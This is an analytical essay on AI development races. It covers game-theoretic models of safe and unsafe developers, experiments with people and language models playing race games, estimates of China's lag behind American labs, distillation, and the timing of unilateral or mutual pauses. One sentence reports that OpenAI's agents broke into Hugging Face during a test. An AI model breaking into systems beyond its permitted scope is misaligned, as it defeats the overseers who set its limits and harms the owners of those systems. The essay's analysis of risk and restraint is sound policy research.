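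The arithmetic supports the claim that one country's restraint achieves little, but it doesn't show that restraint does harm. If the others decide independently, one laboratory's abstention can only lower the chance of a release. It backfires only if it makes the others likelier to act, or if the abstaining laboratory would have released the system first and more safely. In the example, a common rule that halved each laboratory's probability to 0.1 would lower the chance of a release from 67 to 41 per cent, about three times the reduction from one laboratory's abstention.

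Real laboratories don't decide independently, because they read the same research and worry about the same accidents. If they always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be 20 per cent regardless of how many there were, and one laboratory's abstention would not change it.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Competitors also have a reason to act when they gain by being first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. At each step, a developer either follows safety precautions at a cost and advances at normal speed, or skips them at no cost and advances faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). Until somebody wins, the developers also share some income at every step in proportion to their speed.

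A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the chance of this grows with the share of steps at which it skips them. If it is caught skipping them at a step, it earns nothing from that step. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something else, rather than assuming that developers work out the best strategy. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start by taking them and then copy their rival's last move.

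If the prize is near and very large, income earned along the way hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also expect half each but finish 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 1.5 times as much per unit of time unless a disaster strikes. If *p* is the chance of disaster, both do better if both are safe when 1 > 1.5 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 33 per cent.

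Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which adds up to 0.5. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. It also works 1.5 times as fast, which brings its total to 2.25 before allowing for disaster. Safety spreads only if 0.5 > 2.25 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of disaster for an unsafe developer, so *p* must be above 78 per cent.

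When the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but they race unsafely anyway, so a rule requiring precautions helps them. Above 78 per cent, they take precautions without a rule. Below 33 per cent, Han and colleagues conclude that such a rule does harm, because it slows everybody down and prevents too few disasters to make up for the delay.

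That conclusion depends on who bears the losses from a disaster. Han and colleagues count the developers' own losses and, in one version, their competitors' losses, though including those doesn't change these thresholds. They don't count losses to anyone outside the race. If a disaster also caused the public losses worth ten times the prize, precautions would be worth taking once *p* exceeded about 3 per cent. The finding that regulation can do harm therefore applies much better to a product that fails and ruins its maker than to an escaped pathogen.

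Detection hardly matters in a short race. In the main example, the prize is worth 100 per step and the income developers share only 4, so losing one step's income is a trivial penalty. A regulator that can only take away current profits would do little to deter a laboratory that expects to win the whole market.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care mostly about current income. Two safe developers each earn 1 per step, while two unsafe ones each earn 2 if nobody finds them out. Developers as a group do better without precautions as long as the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent, but those who copy their rivals' moves can sustain safety once that chance exceeds 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, developers may therefore be more cautious than is best for them as a group, so Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes monitor less and encourage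 more risk. They also found that this excess caution disappears if a disaster hurts both competitors equally, which makes it a fragile reason to relax the rules.

More competitors make a short race harder to keep safe. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every rival is safe too, and a larger group more often contains somebody who isn't. With four rivals who are each safe 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are safe is only 41 per cent. Han and colleagues derive the risk above which developers choose safety by themselves as

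1 − 1 / (1.5 × *n* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*))

| Developers in the race (*n*) | All are better off safe if the risk is above | They choose safety without a rule if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

If one of five developers leaves, the figure in the last column falls only from 94 to 92 per cent. If one of three leaves, it falls from 88 to 78 per cent, and if one of two leaves, there is no race.

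### Unequal competitors

In Han's model, all developers compete with one another on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places them in networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. On a regular grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have only a few, unsafe behaviour became rarer for almost every combination of speed and risk. It fell further when a developer's neighbours were also likely to be each other's neighbours.

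A common explanation for similar results in games about cooperation is that others copy well-connected players, who play more often and so can earn more. If a well-connected developer cuts corners, its neighbours soon do the same and it loses its advantage. A safe one benefits when its neighbours copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore influence a whole industry by regulating a minority of its members.

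This means some firms' restraint matters more than others'. Restraint by a company that competes in search, office software and cloud computing might influence more developers than restraint by ten small ones. But the result applies to markets where firms meet different rivals in different places. If the prize is a single lead in frontier AI, every serious developer competes with all the others, which is much closer to Han's original game. The networks also had 100 to 1,024 developers, whereas only a handful of companies can train a frontier model.

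### People and language models in the race

Researchers have tried versions of Han's game on people and AI models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units but could then lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

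The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. People's prior willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The experimenters then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people responded mainly to their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other had played unsafe. There was weaker evidence that players who were behind took more risks, and this result depended on what else the analysis included.

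The rules explain part of this. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. At the highest risk level, that round carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but the player can still expect about 99 units, instead of the 59 it would get by also staying safe. If both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7. A player therefore gains by cutting slightly more corners than its opponent, but if both keep trying to do this, both end up much worse off.

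These races always had two players, so they can't show what happens when competitors join or leave. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to groups of three, four and five, with language models as the players. The study recruited no new people and instead compared the models' two-player races with 340 records from the earlier experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models.

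The reported comparison of larger groups covers only two small OpenAI models, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The table shows the share of unsafe choices, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. Pham and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. They also had no matching two-player races.

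The models also may not have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In other tests, they told models that the company's executive was cautious or liked risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because the results depend so much on one sentence of instructions, they are poor evidence for or against Han's prediction.

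### Laboratories that share a danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a quantitative model of a race among AI laboratories in one country. In the model, each laboratory has its own computing power and decides how much of it to use to make its AI more capable. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

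In the central case, three laboratories each spend half their computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe on the way is 75 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls them illustrative. Readers can use the model to see how the danger changes with the number of laboratories, but not to estimate how dangerous AI is.

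Gan measures danger as a monthly rate and adds it up over the whole period. Three laboratories acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced this total by 0.0025, enough to offset receiving their profits a month later. A laboratory acting alone demands a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. It bears only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075, and the rest of the increase comes from the fear of losing the prize.

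| Laboratories | Reduction in danger that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 0.050 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 0.106 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth laboratory changes nothing in Gan's model, because four already spend as much on research as the model allows. Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the laboratories, so the added risk in the table comes entirely from faster racing. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, each may spend less on research, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

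Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. They kept the industry's total resources fixed, whereas Gan gives every new laboratory its own computers. The difference matters when a company leaves. If its staff and chips go to its competitors, the industry's total resources stay the same, but fewer firms are racing, so they should devote a smaller share to speed. If the company keeps its chips idle, the total falls as well.

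Gan also calculated what happens if one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research. Its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what a common rule would achieve. Under the accounting rule, *L* is zero because nobody takes over the restrained laboratory's work, and *R* is roughly −0.2 because the rivals slow down too.

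The rivals' response depends on how many of them there are. Gan found that when a laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than *n*(*n* − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. Below those levels, the rivals speed up if they have spare computing power. Adding competitors can therefore by itself change *R* from negative to positive.

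On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan expects it not to slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would race faster and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With a common limit on research, the same share would bring it down to 4 per cent. The model probably exaggerates how hard laboratories would race, because in it they earn nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by moving computers from that work to research.

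The number of laboratories would stop mattering in one case, if all of them published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan calculates that they would slow down as much as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

These results depend on how much danger is assumed. In Gan's analysis, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points when the starting chance is 75 per cent, but by 21 points when it is 25 per cent.

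### One exit from a crowded race

In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Going from four to three lowers it by six points, and going from five to four doesn't change it. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually make a race more dangerous. A competitor that leaves a crowded race therefore can't expect to make it much safer, and in an ordinary market nearly all of the work it gives up will go to others.

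But the company might also have become less careful if it had stayed. Suppose it has nine equal competitors, so that *L* is 0.9, and each is 1.5 times as dangerous as the company is now. If staying in the competition would have made the company 40 per cent more dangerous, *k* is only 1.07, and leaving slightly lowers the total harm.

More competitors push *L* up towards 1, which makes it easier for restraint to backfire. They can also push *k* down towards 1, because everyone ends up skipping the same precautions, and this makes backfiring harder. If both happen, one company's exit does little good and little harm. In Gan's race among four laboratories, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 75 percentage points, while one laboratory's departure would lower it by six.

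## How long a lead survives restraint

A common rule could stop American laboratories from racing one another, but it would not bind China, which would go on doing its own research and learning from what the Americans had already built. How long the United States could slow down before China overtook it depends on how much of China's progress comes from that learning.

### Catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which is the progress it gets from the leader's published ideas, copied model outputs or stolen secrets. Diffusion closes a share *d* of the gap *G* every month, so it helps the follower more when the gap is larger.

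If the leader stops, the gap shrinks each month by *a* + *dG*. To find out when it reaches zero, add the constant *a*/*d* to the gap. The sum, *G* + *a*/*d*, also shrinks by *a* + *dG* a month, which is *d* times the sum itself. Anything that loses a fixed share of itself all the time decays exponentially, so after *T* months the sum has fallen to (*G* + *a*/*d*) × exp(−*dT*). The follower draws level when the gap is gone and only *a*/*d* remains:

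(*G* + *a*/*d*) × exp(−*dT*) = *a*/*d*

Solving for *T* gives the catch-up time:

***T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d***

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, so *G* is 6 when progress is measured in months of the leader's former speed. The follower has kept pace by advancing 1 unit a month, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion, so *d* is 0.8/6, or 0.133. The catch-up time is then ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, which is twice the lead.

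| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Follower's monthly progress | Part due to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The follower closes two-thirds of the gap in the first six months, then advances slowly because it has less and less to copy. Sheehan's water skier slows down when the boat does, but here the follower also makes a little progress through its own research. If it had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

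The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for both figures to hold. Nobody has measured this share directly. In the simple version above, it is 80 per cent. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share rises to 94 per cent with a four-month lead and falls to 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

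### The slowest speed that keeps a lead

Most proposals would slow the leader rather than stop it. If the leader moves at speed *v*, the gap grows by *v* and shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month, so it settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, but it eventually overtakes a slower one unless that leader reaches its goal first.

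In the worked example, the threshold is a fifth of the leader's former speed.

| Leader's speed | Where the gap settles | How long the leader could then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 2.3 months | 6.9 months |
| One fifth | close to zero | hardly at all |
| One tenth | the follower passes after about 16 months | |

A leader that halves its speed stays ahead permanently, but it loses almost half of the time it could later stop without being overtaken. Near the threshold, its lead is too small to matter.

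Gan's full model adds computing power that doubles every six months and AI that speeds up AI research. When both countries' AI is equally capable, the follower's own research runs at 0.131 of the leader's full pace. Because research speed in the model rises only with the square root of computing power, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by spending 0.86 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, instead of the usual 50 per cent. If it spends 0.5 per cent on this and a quarter on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

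These thresholds are probably too generous to the leader. Gan estimates that the follower's research achieves what the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its computing power. The Institute for Progress's estimate of a sixteenfold American advantage implies about 6 per cent. Putting that ratio into Gan's formula raises the follower's own speed to about a quarter of the leader's and the minimum research share to about 3 per cent. For a follower at roughly that speed, 0.27 of the leader's, Gan found a catch-up time of 9.1 months instead of 12.

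### Simulated risks

Gan uses the model to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The percentages are illustrative because they rest on the same AI Futures Project scenario, with its 18 months and 75 per cent risk, that Gan used to model American laboratories. Gan also assumed that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than any single percentage.

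In the model, danger builds up with each month a powerful system is in use and with each advance made in training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of safety research at the usual 5 per cent of computing power cuts later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the leader pauses for a year and moves all its capability research to safety, Gan's formula implies a cut to about 11 per cent. Some of that gain disappears after the pause, because the leader restarts with four times the computing power and moves through the later stages faster.

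The chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety, and 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. The follower's cooperation lowers the risk by only two more percentage points because the follower starts behind and, for most of the year, has no very dangerous system to run. Cooperation matters more for longer pauses. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being passed, but a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent if each side can monitor the other.

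All these figures are for the case where the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's project. Gan also calculated what happens if the second country carries on to the same dangerous stage.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of that risk caused by the follower | Risk if both run to the end |
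|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the computing power to customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Always spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Always spends 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |

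If the second country does carry on, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, and the 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7. So the good result for a unilateral pause depends on an assumption much like Trump's, that whoever finishes first decides the outcome for everyone. Someone who doubts that AI confers so much power, as Bauschard does, has reason to doubt the 29 per cent figure too.

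When the leader and follower both run to the end, the follower's own safety work matters most. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, the leader's pause would leave a risk of 62 per cent. If the follower kept its slower pace but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 per cent. A leader that pauses and publishes its safety findings could do much more good than one that keeps them secret. Stafford and colleagues' warning applies here too, though, since safer methods may tempt a rival to deploy sooner.

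### Rules that protect one country and endanger the rest

Two rules in the table make the world more dangerous than an open race. The ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly risk below a limit. The older-model rule makes the leader do its research with AI from some months earlier. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68 per cent. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 per cent.

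Both rules slow the leader at the most dangerous stage. Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A slowed leader spends longer there running its most dangerous systems, while diffusion lets the follower, which has less safety knowledge, catch up. Under the ceiling, the leader's part of the risk falls from 67 to 49 percentage points, but the follower's rises from 13 to 47. The accounting rule's reaction term *R* is about 1.9, so the harm added abroad is nearly twice the harm avoided at home. This estimate is rough because a catastrophe in one country pre-empts one in the other.

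For the 12-month pause, *R* is slightly below zero because the leader stops early, while its models are weaker, and learns enough to make the later stages safer. In this model, a country acting alone would do better to pause early or limit research steadily from the start than to wait and slow down when its models become frightening. That is hard for governments, which usually act after something frightening has happened.

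### How far ahead the United States is

A country must know the size of its lead to know how much time it has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It has also compared open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, with closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. NDTV reported a similar estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a more recent one by Epoch.

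| Who estimated it | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the leading American models | about 8 months |
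| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that they use different tests and different models. They date models by their release, which ChinaTalk thinks understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The understatement may be growing. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic has recently progressed at about twice its earlier rate, an acceleration that is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

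Other measures make the race look closer. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. An article in War on the Rocks cites a gap of 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. But a percentage on a leaderboard doesn't convert into months. Tom's Hardware reports that on another index, the best Chinese model recently scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 per cent.

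Companies' own results are the weakest evidence. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports that Z.ai claimed 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8 per cent reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's result. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. Yet Kimi K3 was far behind in the British and American hacking tests that same month.

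For a government worried about one dangerous ability, a more useful question is when a rival will have it. The usual example is Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed Washington. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) promised a Chinese equivalent by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027.

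### What China gets from American models

Toner (2026) told the US Senate about Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to distil its models through more than 16 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic attributed a distillation campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and several Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from it.

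The Institute for Progress estimated that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs save more time than that, because they also gain from following in other ways. They can wait a few months and buy the same training exercises and specialised data for much less, adopt efficiency improvements that American labs have already proved, and hear about promising techniques. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if its labs could not follow.

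That figure is how far behind China would be today if it had never had anyone to follow. It isn't a catch-up time, but it gives a rough check on Gan's 12 months. If China's own research runs 13 months behind the American frontier, China would reach the point where America stopped within 13 months without copying anything more. At its present pace, it would need 6.5 months. The real catch-up time should lie between the two, as long as China's computing power keeps growing as America's did.

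American companies are now trying to stop other labs from training on their models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting data. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in what distillers collect, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. ChinaTalk describes resellers who give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign proxies, and says some of these resellers sell the conversations as training data. Hiding a coding model's reasoning also leaves its actions visible, because customers must see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and another lab can train on that record.

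A leading country can lengthen its lead by restricting diffusion or restricting chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls are meant to do, lengthens it by 1.3 months. But this ranking depends on the assumed catch-up time of 12 months. Small percentage cuts in the follower's own research add time in proportion to the lead, and small percentage cuts in diffusion add time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, equal cuts add the same amount of time. With the same lead and a nine-month catch-up time, a cut in the follower's own research adds twice as much time as an equal cut in diffusion.

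### Limiting computing power or delaying releases

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shorten the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage (four doublings) is worth 13 months, as the estimates above roughly suggest, American labs would lose a little over three months of lead by giving up half their computing power and about 11 by giving up nine-tenths. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which means each halving would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7 months. These figures leave out distillation, which would help rivals less as the gap narrowed.

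Companies that delay releases would still build better models at full speed. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation, or training on another model's outputs, saves Chinese labs six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap may even widen once unreleased models are counted.

Gan doesn't model a delay that applies only to releases, but it is easy to add to the worked example. If the follower can copy only released models, a six-month delay eventually widens the true gap from six months to 12. If half of the diffusion comes from released models and the other half from theft, staff and conversations, the gap settles at nine. During the six months without new American releases, the follower would close in on the existing models just as if the leader had stopped development. The gap between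 released models would shrink from six months to about two, while the true gap grew to nearly eight. A government that judged the delay by public leaderboards might abandon it just as it began to work.

Delaying a release also does nothing about the dangers of building and testing the models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and longer testing would have given them more opportunities. Delays protect the public from misuse and reduce what rivals learn, while limits on computing power slow the development of systems that their developers might be unable to control. Governments can use both, as ChinaTalk points out.

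In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that if AI research becomes automated enough to pose severe risks, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, and they want to extend the lead over China in the meantime.

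### How the lead could run out sooner

Gan's follower relies heavily on copying because it has little computing power. If China obtained more computing power, it would copy less and catch up faster, even if it still started six months behind.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (Gan's main case) | 81% | 12.0 months |
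| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 0% | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the leader can stop for less time than its lead, because the follower has today's computing power, twice what the leader had when it made the same progress six months earlier.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) sees China narrowing the gap through smuggled, rented and home-made chips, espionage and distillation. In Anthropic's less hopeful scenario for 2028, China nears the frontier because the United States loosens its chip controls or fails to build on its lead. At present the trend seems to run the other way. Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips in Asian data centres, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT,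 performs 1 quadrillion operations a second at a common level of precision, while Nvidia lists 35 quadrillion for its Rubin chip in dense workloads. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced serious bottlenecks.

Qian thinks China's other strengths would do little to help it surge ahead during a slowdown. Cheap electricity can't replace advanced chips, and Chinese and American labs train mostly on the same internet data. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. This last point is less reassuring than the others because it covers years when the United States had the most exciting work. A long pause on frontier research might send some of those researchers elsewhere.

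Theft is harder to fit into the model because diffusion closes the gap gradually, while a spy who copies the weights of the leader's best AI model closes most of it in a day. The follower would still need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it, so it would not immediately match the leader's pace. But a leader that had planned a year's pause would have to end it at once or continue it knowing that its rival had nearly caught up. Amodei's insistence on guarding weights makes sense for this reason alone.

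A country could also stop too early. In Gan's analysis, a pause works best at the very start of the dangerous period if that period lasts 18 months. If it lasts 36 months, the best time to start is nearly 15 months in, and even then the pause only cuts the risk from 87 per cent in a race to 49 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how long the period will be. A country that stops for a year and then finds that the serious danger is still two years away will have no lead left when the danger arrives.

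Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead assumes that a lost lead does not return. In Gan's model, part of it does. If the leader in the worked example stops for a year, loses its whole lead and then returns to full speed, it regains half of its former lead in about five months, because the follower again has to work mostly by itself until there is something to copy. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Under the model's assumptions, a month's pause would at first shorten the lead by nearly a month, but the leader would regain half of that loss within five months.

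The lead may also grow if the leader waits before slowing down. Suppose AI doubles the leader's speed, as METR's report suggests may be happening at Anthropic, while the follower's own research continues at its old pace. The gap would eventually more than double, and a halt could then last about 17 months instead of 12. This is the best argument for getting further ahead before slowing down, but a leader who kept following it would never slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

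## Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

A country that slows down alone can do so only while its lead lasts. If its rival also slowed down, both could hold back for much longer. Whether the rival would do so depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, especially whether it prefers getting ahead alone to both sides holding back.

### How each side ranks the outcomes

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and advancing. Each faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, both advance, it advances alone, or it holds back alone. Game theorists have names for the most important ways of ranking these outcomes.

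| Game | Typical ranking, from best to worst | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | advance alone, both advance, both hold back, hold back alone | advance | advance |
| Prisoner's dilemma | advance alone, both hold back, both advance, hold back alone | advance | advance |
| Stag hunt | both hold back, advance alone, both advance, hold back alone | hold back | advance |
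| Harmony | both hold back, hold back alone, advance alone, both advance | hold back | hold back |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would be better off if both held back, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. A country that holds back alone gets its worst outcome and doesn't change its rival's choice. The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In that game, each country wants to hold back if the other does, and advances only if it fears the other will advance. One country's restraint can therefore persuade the other to hold back too, provided the other can see it and believe it.

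Anyone who says that China would never slow down is assuming a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this assumption by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure by definition. But this measure leaves out the risk of a disaster that would hurt both countries, which is the main reason anyone proposes a pause.

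The risk of a disaster can make two rivals better off if both are careful than if both are reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who both cut corners earned 2 units each per round, while two careful players earned 1 each, so on income alone the game was a deadlock. Over an average race, with an even chance of the prize, two reckless players could each expect 68 units before accounting for disaster, and two careful ones 59. But the reckless players could also lose everything, and if the chance of that was above 13 per cent, both would have done better if both had been careful. Cutting corners still earned a player more in any single round.

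### Whether AI is an ordinary arms race

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that hurrying to build AI can be the losing move. In a classic arms race, one side could in principle get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might also try. She also pointed out that the payoffs differ within a country. Most people don't much care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors do, and talk of an arms race serves their interests.

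*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, assigns a country 1 for victory, −1 for defeat, −9 for a disaster and 0 if both sides hold back. It assumes that if both advance, each has an even chance of winning.

| Outcome for one country | Value if AI has a 5% chance of causing disaster | Value if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
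| It advances alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both advance | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

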